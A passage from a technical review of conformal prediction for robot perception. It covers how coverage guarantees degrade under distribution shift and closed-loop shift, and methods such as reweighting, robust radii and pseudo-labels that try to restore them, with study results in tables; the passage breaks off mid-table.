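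The engineer has to choose the weights without looking at the scores, and the robot needs labelled examples from the new conditions. A warehouse robot might get these from a laser that measures the true distance once the robot reaches the pallet, but a detector on a public road has no obvious source of labels.

### From rendered to real images

Spacecraft that service satellites need to estimate a satellite's pose from camera images. Labelled images from orbit are scarce, so engineers train and calibrate on rendered ones. Chenni and colleagues measured how this affects coverage, using Yang and Pavone's keypoint circles with 11 keypoints. They set the threshold on rendered images and tested it on real photographs of a satellite mock-up, 6,740 taken in soft light and 2,791 under a harsh lamp that imitates the sun.

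| Target coverage | Actual coverage, soft light | Actual coverage, harsh light |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% |

Coverage met the 95% target but fell far below the lower ones, so a test at 95% alone would have missed the loss. This is probably because the network makes very small errors on most rendered images and large errors on a few. A 70% target sets the threshold among the small errors, and errors on real images almost always exceed it. A 95% target sets the threshold among the large errors, where it happens to be high enough to cover most real images.

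These figures also show how loose the total variation bound can be. In harsh light, coverage at the 70% target fell short by 68.5 percentage points, so the total variation distance d must be at least about 0.685. At the 90% target, the bound therefore guarantees no more than about 21.5% coverage, although actual coverage was 66.0%. The bound can be this loose because d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and coverage depends on the probability of only one event, a score at or below the threshold.

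Some failures are detectable because the pose set is empty. In the others, the set looks normal but does not contain the true pose. At the 90% target, these silent failures occurred in 8.0% of all images in soft light and 18.1% in harsh light. At the 80% target, they occurred in about 41% of images in both kinds of light.

### Fog and night on the road

Taylor and colleagues, who limited the average share of missed objects to 20%, also measured what happens without a separate confidence threshold for each condition. They used a frozen YOLOv8x detector trained on COCO. They counted an object as missed if no box of the right broad class, such as "vehicle" or "person", both overlapped it enough and passed the threshold.

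The first test used DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. With one threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. The miss rate in fog exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits into calibration and test images. The threshold could still meet the limit on average over the whole collection, but a car driving through fog for an hour would face the higher miss rate the whole time.

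With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the YOLOv8x detector missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects in every condition and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. Although the detector was trained on ordinary photographs, which differ greatly from these conditions, its miss rate stayed within the limit because each threshold was calibrated for the weather in which it was used.

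The second test used BDD100K driving scenes and had a clearer mismatch. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, depending on the weather. A shift can raise the average of a loss between 0 and 1 by at most the total variation distance between the loss's two distributions, so the distance between clear days and nights was at least about 0.08 to 0.16. Calibrating separately for each night condition brought the miss rate back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which makes the bound of little practical use at night with this detector.

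A stricter limit of 10% may be impossible to meet, because between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at the lowest confidence that Taylor and colleagues recorded. Using a separate threshold for each weather condition requires recognising the weather from the camera image, but their attempts to do this failed to distinguish fog from other conditions.

Taylor and colleagues have finished these measurements and are also developing a setting that lets the user choose how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed object. A separate model estimates the probability that each box is real, and the system keeps the boxes with a high enough probability. The model, fitted on 21,831 BDD100K frames, was well calibrated on other BDD100K images, but in DAWN fog, 17% of the boxes it gave a probability of about 9% were real. The probabilities therefore have the same weakness under shift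 as a conformal threshold. The team plans to recalibrate the probabilities for each condition and to apply conformal risk control to the new setting, which would give it a bound on missed objects in each condition, but has not yet done either.

### Segmentation masks in a new hospital

The available segmentation results for driving don't measure coverage loss under changed conditions. *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (2024) tested its method on Cityscapes street scenes, but it split one set of validation images into calibration and test halves, so the two halves had matching conditions.

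In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) directly measured the effect of changed conditions on a network that outlines organs in CT scans. They used 236 calibration scans from one collection to set a separate probability threshold for each of 12 organs. Each threshold was meant to keep the average share of missed organ volume at or below 10%, with 90% confidence over the choice of calibration scans. They then applied the same thresholds to 163 scans from a different collection, which included patients with cancer and patients who had had surgery.

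The average missed share exceeded the 10% limit for seven organs. It rose from 6.3% to 29.7% for the duodenum and from 6.4% to 14.3% for the right kidney, but only from 6.3% to 8.5% for the liver. Two of the five organs that stayed within the limit were the adrenal glands, whose threshold was zero, so the mask included the entire scan. Only the bladder, liver and stomach met the limit with a useful threshold.

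A small calibration set can hide such a shift. When Adhikary and colleagues calibrated on 59 scans instead of 236, typically only two organs exceeded the limit in the new collection. With fewer scans, the method needs a larger safety margin, so it lowers the thresholds and marks more of the image. These larger masks offset part of the shift's effect. A threshold may therefore hold up at a new site because its margin is wide, and the shift at the next site may exceed that margin.

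The cause of the extra errors is unknown. They were about equally common in patients with and without major surgery, and the collection has no information about the scanners. Adhikary and colleagues recalibrated on labelled scans from the new collection rather than correcting only for the difference in images, since the relation between image and label may also have changed. This would happen, for example, if two hospitals drew the end of the duodenum in different places. With 25 scans, six organs met the limit again with masks in which at least half of the marked volume belonged to the organ, but this was not enough for the other six, including the duodenum.

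A robot team moving to a new site could do the same with locally labelled images, but how many it would need depends on the network and the object class. All 25 scans came from the same source as the test scans, so they provide little evidence about a third hospital.

### When a shift raises coverage

Coverage rises if the new conditions produce lower scores. Zhang and Alanwar calibrated a vehicle predictor on recorded traffic moving slower than 5 metres per second. Against a target of 90%, coverage was 89.7% on other slow vehicles and 99.8% on faster ones. They explain that fast vehicles tend to drive straight and are easier to predict. But their score divides each error by the model's uncertainty estimate, so the model must also have overestimated its uncertainty for fast vehicles.

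The study's conclusion that coverage holds or rises under a change of speed is true only for the direction tested, from slow vehicles to fast ones. A threshold calibrated on fast vehicles would have been lower and would probably have covered fewer than 90% of the slow ones.

In a simulation from *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a covariate shift towards less noisy inputs raised coverage from 90.0% to 94.6% and left the intervals about 18% wider than necessary. For a robot, too much coverage is safer than too little, but it can make the boxes around obstacles so large that the robot finds no free path between them.

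An engineer might therefore calibrate on conditions harder than any the robot is likely to meet. This works only if those conditions produce higher nonconformity scores. A detector that gives low confidence to everything in heavy rain may have lower input-scaled scores there than in light mist, where it makes confident errors.

### How little of the evidence comes from robots

None of these measurements comes from a robot at work. Chenni and colleagues tested one network on laboratory images of a satellite mock-up. Taylor and colleagues tested one detector on existing photographs. The segmentation result comes from one network and one pair of hospital collections. Larger controlled tests exist for image classifiers. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), their coverage fell from 87% to 50% as artificial noise increased,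 but added noise is a poor substitute for a dirty lens or a new building.

Recorded images also leave out the effect of the robot's actions on what its camera sees. In a recording, the next frame is the same whatever threshold the engineer chooses. A robot that draws larger boxes in fog may brake earlier or take another route, and its camera then records scenes that differ from those in the calibration set.

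## What happens when the robot's own actions change what it sees?

Suppose the pallet robot can reach its goal through a wide aisle or a shortcut between two racks. In the wide aisle it sees the pallets from the front, and a margin of 0.20 m covers 90% of its distance errors. In the shortcut it sees them at an angle and needs a margin of 0.50 m for the same coverage. The planner uses the shortcut only if the margin is below 0.30 m, because a larger margin leaves too little space to drive through.

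An engineer calibrates in the wide aisle and sets the margin to 0.20 m. The planner then sends the robot through the shortcut, where this margin covers fewer than 90% of the errors. Recalibrating on data from the shortcut raises the margin to 0.50 m, so the planner sends the robot back to the wide aisle, where the next calibration gives 0.20 m again. The margin keeps alternating between these two values, and it is too small whenever the robot is in the shortcut.

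The new margin changed the robot's policy (the rule it uses to choose actions), and the new policy led it to viewpoints with different errors, even though nothing in the warehouse had changed. *Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) calls this closed-loop distribution shift, or closed-loop shift for short.

### Thresholds from an old policy

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a similar loop with a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictor assumed a straight path. The car kept a calibrated distance from the predicted path, so changing that distance changed the car's route, which in turn changed the pedestrian's.

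A threshold that was calibrated once and never updated covered almost none of the pedestrian's actual paths, against a target of 90%. That threshold was about 0.54 in the simulation's distance units, while a method that allowed for the shift settled at about 0.78. Recalibrating on 1,000 new runs after every policy change also failed at first. Each threshold came from the previous policy, so coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the threshold had stabilised.

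The loss is sometimes smaller. In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others, and every method avoided collisions in all runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the five drones had trained alongside neighbours that also avoided collisions, so a change in one drone's policy had little effect on them.

### Treating a whole run as one case

Frames from one run depend on each other, partly because each action determines what the camera records next. An engineer can allow for any such dependence by treating the whole run, or episode, as one calibration example. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026), short for episode-normalized conformal prediction, does this for vision-and-language navigation, in which a robot follows a written instruction through a building. At each step, a network assigns a probability to every available move and to stopping. The prediction set contains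 the actions that might be correct, and the robot can ask for help when the set is large.

In the simplest version, the score of a step is

(1 − p)/(2 − p_max),

where p is the probability of the correct action and p_max is the highest probability of any action. When the network is less sure, the denominator is larger, which lets more actions into the set. The episode's score is the highest score among its steps. Suppose the correct actions on a three-step route have probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, and the highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The step scores are 0.09, 0.50 and 0.17, so the episode's score is 0.50.

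Split conformal prediction then sets a threshold on the episode scores. As with the worst-keypoint score for poses, a threshold that bounds the highest score also bounds all the others. If the episodes are exchangeable, there is a probability of at least 1 − α that the prediction sets contain the correct action at every step of an episode, however long the route is.

Feliren and colleagues compared ENCP with a method that pools the steps of all episodes. They calibrated four navigation networks in familiar buildings of the R2R dataset and tested them in new ones. At a 90% target, the pooled method covered 85% to 89% of correct actions, and ENCP covered 94% to 99%. ENCP's sets were also larger. For the network DUET with the score above, they averaged 6.7 actions, compared with 2.6 for the pooled method. Feliren and colleagues say that the pooled method fell short in every test, but in their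 results for a second dataset, REVERIE, it met all its targets with one of the two networks.

These figures are shares of steps, but the theorem guarantees coverage of whole routes. Whole-route coverage matched its target when the calibration and test episodes came from a random split of one pool. In new buildings, it fell below the target in all but one of the tested conditions because the test episodes were no longer exchangeable with the calibration episodes.

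Calibrating on episodes doesn't solve closed-loop shift either, since the guarantee requires the same policy to produce the calibration and test episodes. In one simulation, DUET received the correct action whenever its prediction set had more than eight actions. It received help 32.3% of the time, and its success rate rose from 71.2% to 91.1%. But each supplied action changed the rest of the route, and Feliren and colleagues note that the coverage result does not apply to these assisted routes.

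### Treating a whole room as one case

The robot's actions affect which parts of a room it sees, but not which room it is in or where the furniture stands. Mei and colleagues therefore use rooms as calibration examples and consider every position from which the robot might look.

The score of a room is the smallest inflation that makes the predicted boxes cover all visible obstacles from every position in a fixed set. If u(s) is the inflation needed at position s, the score is

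U = maxₛ u(s).

In the warehouse example, this score would include both routes. The margin would start at 0.50 m or more and stay the same whichever route the planner chose.

The method takes the 15 most likely boxes from each view and checks whether together they cover the obstacles, without matching individual boxes to obstacles. If the detector misses a chair, the other boxes have to grow until they cover it, so missed objects raise the score. Obstacles hidden from a position don't count at that position.

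Mei and colleagues calibrated the detector 3DETR in 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m by 8 m with one to five chairs. They give the number of sampled positions as 400 in one place and 2,000 in another. The earlier conference version of *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) gives 2,000, which would mean 800,000 views across the 400 rooms.

They required 85% coverage (α = 0.15) with 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration rooms. The Beta distribution for calibration-conditional coverage then puts the threshold at about the 357th smallest of the 400 scores, rather than the 341st, which the ordinary rule would use.

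### Why the result holds for any planner

The proof has four steps.

1. The rooms are independent draws from one distribution, so their scores are too. With 99% confidence, the calibrated threshold q̂ is high enough that a new room has U ≤ q̂ with a probability of at least 85%.
2. Because U is a maximum, U ≤ q̂ means that the inflated boxes cover all visible obstacles from every sampled position.
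3. A planner that uses only these positions can visit them in any order, and none of its views will show a visible obstacle as free space.
4. A safe planner keeps the robot within known free space and rejects any action that would make a later collision unavoidable. The robot therefore doesn't collide.

The 15% chance of failure applies once per room, no matter how many images the robot takes or how the planner chooses its path.

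The inflated boxes can block much of a room at first. As the robot moves, a map filter shrinks the blocked area by keeping only the overlap between the occupied areas from successive views. For example, if one view blocks the strip from 2 m to 5 m along a wall and the next blocks 3 m to 6 m, only 3 m to 5 m stays blocked. The filter adds newly cleared areas to the known free space. Hidden areas stay unknown and off limits to the planner.

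This filter would be risky if the guarantee applied only to single views, because one bad view can remove a chair from the map for the rest of the run. If each view had a 15% chance of such an error, independently of the others, a run with 20 views would have a 1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96% chance of at least one. The room score avoids this problem because it covers all the views at once.

### Results in simulated rooms

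For comparison, Mei and colleagues calibrated a second version on errors averaged over positions as well as rooms. At α = 0.15, it inflated the boxes by 0.05 m, compared with 0.75 m for the worst-position version. They tested both in 100 new rooms and counted a misdetection if the map showed any part of an obstacle as free at any time during the run. At every level tested, the worst-position version stayed within the allowed misdetection rate and the averaged version exceeded it.

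However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closed-loop shift. The averaged version limits errors per view, but the test counts runs with at least one error, so that version would probably have exceeded the limit even if the robot had visited positions exactly as often as they appeared in the calibration data.

Mei and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the planner. They gave the remaining distance to the goal ten times as much weight, which moved the visited positions further from the calibration distribution.

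| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with a misdetection | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over positions | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Averaged over positions | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | 10 | 2% | 0% |

The averaged version's misdetection rate was ten percentage points higher with the new planner, but in 100 rooms that difference could be due to chance. Its collision rate fell from 14% to 2%, so most misdetections did not cause collisions. The collision figures are also uncertain, because Mei and colleagues report elsewhere that the averaged version was safe in 95% to 99% of rooms.

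The larger margin made the robot slightly less likely to reach its goal. With 2,000 sampled positions, it reached the goal in 90% of rooms, with misdetections in 7% and no collisions. With a simpler method that enlarged boxes more when the detector was less confident, it reached the goal in 97% of rooms, but with misdetections in 67% and collisions in 3%. Using fewer positions meant fewer views to calibrate but also fewer possible paths for the planner, and with 1,050 positions the robot reached its goal in only 47% of rooms.

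Boxes also waste space when a chair stands at an angle to the walls. In rooms with rotated chairs, the required inflation rose to 1.10 m. Mei and colleagues therefore tried occupancy maps, using a network that estimates the distance from each point to the nearest surface. The map marks a point as occupied if this distance is below a threshold. Raising the threshold can only enlarge the occupied area, so the same proof applies. The robot stayed safe and reached its goal more often than with boxes, by 46% according to the abstract and 40% according to the results section.

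### Thirty real rooms

Mei and colleagues then tested the box version on a four-legged robot in 30 furniture layouts, with an inflation of 0.73 m calibrated in simulation. The robot was safe in 90% of runs, against a target of 85%. The averaged version, with an inflation of 0.02 m, had a misdetection in every run and hit a chair in half of them.

In 15 further layouts, the robot moved at an average of 1.5 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s. It collided in 20% of these runs, compared with 66.7% for the averaged version, and reached its goal in 53.3%. The 20% is above the allowed 15%, but it is only three collisions, and a robot with a true rate of 15% would have three or more in 15 runs about 40% of the time. The slower test is also too small to confirm the target, since three collisions in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate above 25%.

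The real rooms didn't satisfy the conditions of the theorem, because they held four to eight chairs while the calibration rooms held one to five. The calibration views also came from a simulator, although Mei and colleagues used depth measurements to keep the difference small. The 90% result is encouraging evidence that the margin works in practice, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that the robot knows its own position and speed. The reported 93.3% reduction in misdetections implies that two of the 30 slower runs had misdetections, so at least one of the three collisions probably had another cause, such as an error in the robot's position or movement. Obstacles have to stay still too, because a person could walk into space that the filter has already marked as free. The guarantee covers only the sampled positions, but a real robot also takes images between them.

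### When several robots change their margins

In a team, changing one robot's margin can change the other robots' errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) simulates ground robots and drones that track a target together. Each robot draws an ellipse that should contain the target. The robot's margin affects the size of its ellipse and how much its measurements count in the shared estimate, so changing the drones' margin also changes the ground robots' estimates.

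Cherenson and Panagou treat each mission as one calibration example and calibrate a separate margin for each type of robot. A robot's score is its largest error during the mission. If one of five drones is allowed to fail, the mission score for drones is the fourth smallest of their five scores. Robots on the same mission can depend on each other in any way, but 300 calibration examples require 300 missions.

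These scores still come from missions with the old margins. To correct for this, the method of Cherenson and Panagou, like the earlier one of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, uses a bound on how strongly the scores react to a change in margin. For a single margin, let q be the threshold calibrated with the old margin r_old. Let κ be the most that the score can rise per metre of change in the margin. The new margin then has to satisfy

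r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r_old|.

Any run that would have scored at most q with the old margin scores at most r_new with the new one, so the coverage guarantee still holds. For example, if r_old = 2 m, q = 1 m and κ = 0.5, the smallest valid new margin is 1.33 m, since 1 + 0.5 × (2 − 1.33) ≈ 1.33. With this kind of correction, coverage in the car and pedestrian simulation stayed at its target while the threshold shrank.

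For a team of robots, Cherenson and Panagou replace |r_new − r_old| with the distance between the old and new lists of margins, so a change to the drones' margin also adds to the margin the ground robots need. In the tracking test, coverage stayed above its 90% target for both types of robot. When the shift was ignored by setting κ = 0, coverage didn't consistently reach the target. When each robot was calibrated separately, coverage for the ground robots briefly fell below it.

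*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) instead gives conditions under which repeated recalibration settles. Its method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods in simulations with two and three agents. Cherenson and Panagou point out that the method doesn't guarantee coverage after each update.

Cherenson and Panagou's guarantee requires independent missions from one distribution, safe initial margins, and a known κ. The warehouse robot has no finite κ, because a tiny change in its margin around 0.30 m switches the route and makes the errors jump. For a task in which drones carry a load together, Cherenson and Panagou derive κ from the robots' equations and get 0.11 for light drones and 0.32 for heavy ones. For tracking, they use 1.6 for ground robots and 11.6 for drones.

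When κ is this large, margins shrink slowly and can't grow step by step. At κ = 11.6, an update can close at most 1/12.6, or about 8%, of the gap between the current margin and a lower threshold. If the new threshold is above the current margin and κ ≥ 1, no increase satisfies the rule, because the score could rise by at least as much as the margin. The method then resets all the robots to their initial margins.

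The robots also need a record of their true errors after each mission. The simulator recorded the target's actual position, but a real team would need another way to measure it.

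## Can the guarantee be restored when the shift is known or bounded?

Recalibrating on labelled images from the new conditions restores coverage, but a robot that has just driven into fog has none. An engineer may still know something about the shift, such as how often the robot will work at night or how much larger its errors could become. Several methods use this knowledge to compute a new threshold from the old calibration set.

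### Reweighting the calibration images

Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each input x gets a weight w(x), which is how many times likelier that input is in deployment than in calibration. The threshold is the lowest score t for which

(sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration examples with scores up to t) ≥ (1 − α) × (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

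The new input's own weight w(x) appears only on the right because its score is unknown. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule.

To see why weighting works, suppose we know all n + 1 examples but not which one is the new case. Without a shift, each is equally likely to be the new one. If the inputs have shifted, each example's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight. Coverage in the new conditions is therefore at least 1 − α, provided that the examples are independent draws, the weights are exact and the right answer for each input stays the same.

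Suppose an engineer has 1,000 calibration images, 20 of them taken at night, and the robot will now work at night half the time. A night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25 and a day image gets 0.5/0.98 ≈ 0.51, so each group has a total weight of 500. Without the weights, 99 calibration errors lie above the 90% threshold. If these included all 20 from the night images, coverage in deployment would be only about 46%. With the weights, at most three night errors can lie above the threshold.

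The threshold now depends heavily on 20 images. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000²/12,755 ≈ 78, so the threshold varies between calibration sets about as much as one based on 78 equally weighted images. Correia and Louizos (2025) also use this measure for weighted calibration sets in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*.

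With only four night images, each would have a weight of 125. A new night image would then have 125/1,125 ≈ 11% of the total weight, which is more than α, so the method could return only an unbounded set. With no night images, the true weight is infinite. Estimated weights can hide this problem if they are large but finite for images taken at dusk, because the threshold will then reflect the errors at dusk rather than at night.

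The guarantee applies to average coverage over the new mixture of day and night. Separate thresholds for day and night would give coverage in each, and the engineer would not need to know the mixture.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend conformal risk control to distribution shift by multiplying each loss by its weight. The allowance for the worst possible loss on a new night image then rises from 1/1,001 ≈ 0.001 to 25/1,025 ≈ 0.024, which uses up about a quarter of a 10% limit.

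### When the weights are wrong or not enough

Engineers rarely know the weights for camera images. They usually estimate them by training a classifier to tell calibration images from deployment images and converting its probabilities into weights. If the classifier can easily tell the two apart, even if only by the colour of the walls, the weights become extreme and unreliable.

Correia and Louizos tested estimated ratios on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial corruptions such as fog and noise. Estimating the ratios directly from the images proved difficult, so they used the classifier's scores for all 1,000 classes. In the heaviest fog, weighting by these ratios raised coverage from 40.5% to 57.8%, still below the 90% target.

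Even exact weights don't restore the guarantee if the right answers change for the same inputs. For example, after the warehouse switches to smaller pallets that look the same, every weight is 1 and the margin stays at 0.40 m, which is far too small.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, separate the effect of changed inputs from the effect of changed answers. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that scores have to move to turn one distribution into another. They place a third distribution between the old and new score distributions, consisting of the scores the new inputs would have if the relation between inputs and answers had not changed. The distance from old to new is at most the sum of the distances from old to third and from third to new. Exact weights remove the first distance,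 which is due to the inputs, and leave the second, which is due to the changed answers.

Xu and colleagues reduce the remaining gap between target and actual coverage by adding a penalty while training the network. On six datasets, the average gap fell to 3.2%, and the prediction sets were 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. Their approach requires retraining, so it can't be used with a frozen detector. It also assumes that the deployment data are a mixture of the training sources, although the proportions can be unknown.

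One bound on the coverage loss is √(2LW), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores and L is the highest density of the old scores. It can be very loose. When the spread of the pallet robot's Gaussian errors doubles, W is about 0.19 m and L is about 3.3 per metre, so the bound is 113 percentage points. The actual loss is 31 points, and the total variation bound is 32.

### Weights chosen in advance

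An engineer who can't estimate the ratios can still set the weights in advance, as Barber and colleagues do when they favour recent examples. These weights don't reduce coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable. Weights that depend on the inputs lack this guarantee, so a badly estimated ratio can reduce coverage even when the distribution hasn't shifted.

If the data are not exchangeable, the bound on the coverage loss depends on unknown total variation distances, so the engineer cannot compute it. Choosing the weights amounts to assuming that these distances are small for the examples with high weights.

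The weights also cannot shrink too quickly. If they shrink by 1% with each step into the past and the record is long, the new case has 1% of the total weight and the effective sample size is about 199. If they shrink by more than α per step, the new case has more than α of the weight and the prediction set is unbounded. At α = 0.1, the weights can therefore shrink by at most 10% per step. At α = 0.001, the limit is 0.1%, and at that rate an example's weight halves after 693 newer examples have arrived.

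### Sets that allow for every shift up to a given size

A robust conformal method uses a radius r instead of weights. The radius limits how far the new score distribution can be from the old one. If r limits the total variation distance, coverage falls by at most r, so the method calibrates at 1 − α + r instead of 1 − α.

For α = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the method uses the 95% quantile. With 99 calibration images, that is the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. If the pallet robot's errors are Gaussian, the margin grows from 0.40 m to about 0.48 m. At r = 0.09, the threshold is the largest of the 99 errors, and the margin is about 0.63 m. If r is α or more, the prediction set is unbounded, because the shift could consist entirely of new cases with enormous errors.

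This guarantee also holds when the answers change, because it depends on the scores rather than the inputs. But the radius must be smaller than the allowed miss rate α, and real shifts can be much larger. The distance between rendered and real spacecraft images in harsh light was at least 0.685, so a robust set with a 90% target would have excluded nothing. At α = 0.001, a new condition in one frame out of a thousand is already too large a shift.

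In *Robust Validation* (2024), Cauchois and colleagues measure the shift with f-divergences, a family of distances that compare how likely each outcome is in the two distributions. One of them is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)² over the calibration distribution, where w is again the likelihood ratio. If this divergence is at most r, an event with probability β in calibration has a probability of at least

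β − √(r·β(1 − β))

in deployment. The method looks for a β at which this lower limit is still 1 − α, and uses the β-quantile of the calibration scores. At r = 0.05 and α = 0.1, β is about 0.949.

The loss shrinks as β approaches 1, so with enough calibration data a finite threshold exists for every finite radius. But the divergence is infinite if the new conditions can produce something that never occurs in calibration. A robot calibrated only by day therefore can't use this method at night.

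The day-and-night example shows why it helps to know the direction of a shift. Increasing the share of night images from 2% to 50% gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.02 × 24² + 0.98 × 0.49² ≈ 11.8. Protecting against every shift of that size requires roughly the 99.92% quantile, so a finite threshold requires at least about 1,200 calibration images. The total variation distance can be as large as 0.48, which makes the total variation set unbounded. Reweighting gave a finite threshold with 1,000 images because the engineer knew that night images had become more common.

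### Small changes everywhere and large changes in a few cases

Total variation distance can be as large when every score changes slightly as when every score changes a lot. Suppose all of a robot's position errors lie between 1 and 2 mm, and a smear on the lens adds 2 mm to each. The old and new errors don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, even though an extra margin of 2 mm would restore the guarantee.

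The Lévy–Prokhorov distance avoids this by using two numbers. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, let every score change by up to ε and, in addition, let a share r of the scores change by any amount. They prove that the highest possible (1 − α)-quantile after such a shift is

(the old quantile at 1 − α + r) + ε.

If haze adds at most ε = 0.05 m to the pallet robot's errors and up to 5% of images change arbitrarily, the margin is 0.48 + 0.05 = 0.53 m. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to the total variation method.

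An engineer may know more about changes in the images than about changes in the scores. If the score changes by at most k per unit of change in the image, multiplying a limit on the image change by k gives ε, the limit on the score change. Aolaritei and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, adding noise to every pixel and replacing up to 5% of the labels with neighbouring ones. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell as the changes grew, while the coverage of their prediction sets stayed at or above the 90% target.

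However, the value of k they used does not guarantee this result. Estimating k from the data gave a very loose bound, so they set k = 2, which turned out to be enough. They also knew the share of replaced labels because they had replaced the labels themselves.

Their third test used iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife-camera photographs with a natural shift to new camera sites. They tried many pairs of ε and r and found that the smallest prediction sets with 90% coverage contained about 7 of the 182 classes. Finding those pairs required the correct labels at the new sites.

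### Using unlabelled images from the new conditions

A robot in fog can collect as many unlabelled images as it needs. For a classifier, these images give partial information about the scores in fog, because the network's output gives a score for every class and the true label's score must be one of them.

Correia and Louizos use this to limit where the new score distribution can be. Let A(s) be the share of deployment images whose lowest class score is at most s, and B(s) the share whose highest class score is at most s. The share whose true score is at most s must lie between B(s) and A(s). The method then chooses weights for the old calibration examples so that their score distribution, F, fits these limits. It does this by minimising

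½ ∫ p(s)·(|F(s) − B(s)| + |F(s) − A(s)| + A(s) − B(s)) ds,

where p is the density belonging to F. This integral is an upper limit on the coverage error averaged over all values of α. The name "optimal transport" comes from the mathematics of the Wasserstein distance, which gives a second, looser version of the limit.

Another version of the method replaces the lowest and highest scores with the scores of two sampled labels. One label is drawn from the network's predicted probabilities, as if they were correct, and the other is drawn uniformly from all classes, as if the predictions were uninformative. The true scores usually lie between the two resulting distributions, but this is not guaranteed.

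The tests on ImageNet-C used 300 labelled clean images, 300 unlabelled corrupted ones and a 90% target. These are the coverage results for fog:

| Fog severity | No correction | Estimated ratios | Lowest and highest scores | Sampled labels | Recalibrated with fog labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 84.6% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| 3 | 67.0% | 77.6% | 92.3% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 40.5% | 57.8% | 79.1% | 81.5% | 90.3% |

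Both versions recovered most of the lost coverage, but neither reached the target in the heaviest fog. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, coverage rose from 6.9% to only 48.7% with one version and 66.2% with the other. On iWildCam, it rose from 79.6% to 85.2% and 88.2%.

A simpler method, which enlarges the prediction sets when the network's probabilities are more spread out, reached 88.2% coverage in the heaviest fog. But when Correia and Louizos also changed the proportions of the classes, its coverage fell to 43.2%, while their two versions stayed at 81.0% and 82.7%.

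There are two reasons not to treat these results as a restored guarantee. The integral limits an average over all values of α, so the error at the 90% target can be larger. Minimising the integral also doesn't identify the true score distribution. Once F lies between A and B, the terms in brackets sum to 2(A − B), and the result depends on the weights only through p. Minimising it further favours scores where A and B are close together, wherever the true scores are.

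This may be why the number of optimisation steps matters. Correia and Louizos used 1,000 steps for the mildest corruptions, 3,000 for the middle level and 5,000 for the strongest. Choosing the number this way on a robot would require knowing how severe the fog was. Correia and Louizos also advise checking for a shift first, because the correction can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift.

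Reweighting can't produce a threshold above the highest calibration score. If every pallet error in fog is larger than any in the calibration set, no choice of weights will cover those errors.

Recalibration can restore coverage but leave the prediction sets too large to be useful. Across all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, sets recalibrated with the correct labels contained an average of 339 of the 1,000 classes, compared with about three for the uncorrected sets.

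### Treating the network's predictions as labels

Another way to use unlabelled images is to calibrate on them as if the network's predictions were correct. These predictions are called pseudo-labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, prove that coverage in the new conditions is then at least

1 − α − (loss on the old data) − (size of the shift).

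The loss counts wrong predictions fully and barely correct ones partly. The shift term is the average distance that images of each class have moved, multiplied by how quickly the network's output can change with the image. The proof assumes that the class proportions stay the same. With α = 0.1, a loss of 0.15 and a shift term of 0.10, the guaranteed coverage is 65%.

This lower limit can't be improved much because of how the scores are defined. A class's score is the highest output among the other classes minus its own output, so it is zero or negative for the predicted class and zero or positive for every other class. Calibrating on pseudo-labels therefore gives a threshold that is zero or negative, and apart from ties the prediction set contains either the predicted class or nothing. If the network is right on 45% of foggy images, coverage can't exceed 45%.

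Siahkali and colleagues enlarge the prediction sets by replacing the pseudo-label with a random class when the network's output is uncertain. They use labelled images from the old conditions to decide how uncertain the output must be. Random classes tend to have higher scores, which raises the conformal threshold. Coverage is never lower than with plain pseudo-labels, but it is not guaranteed to reach the target.

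Both versions were tested at an 80% target on three sets of small images with changed appearance and added noise: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs in 10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes).

| Images | Noise level | Old threshold | Pseudo-labels | Random classes for uncertain images | Recalibrated with labels |
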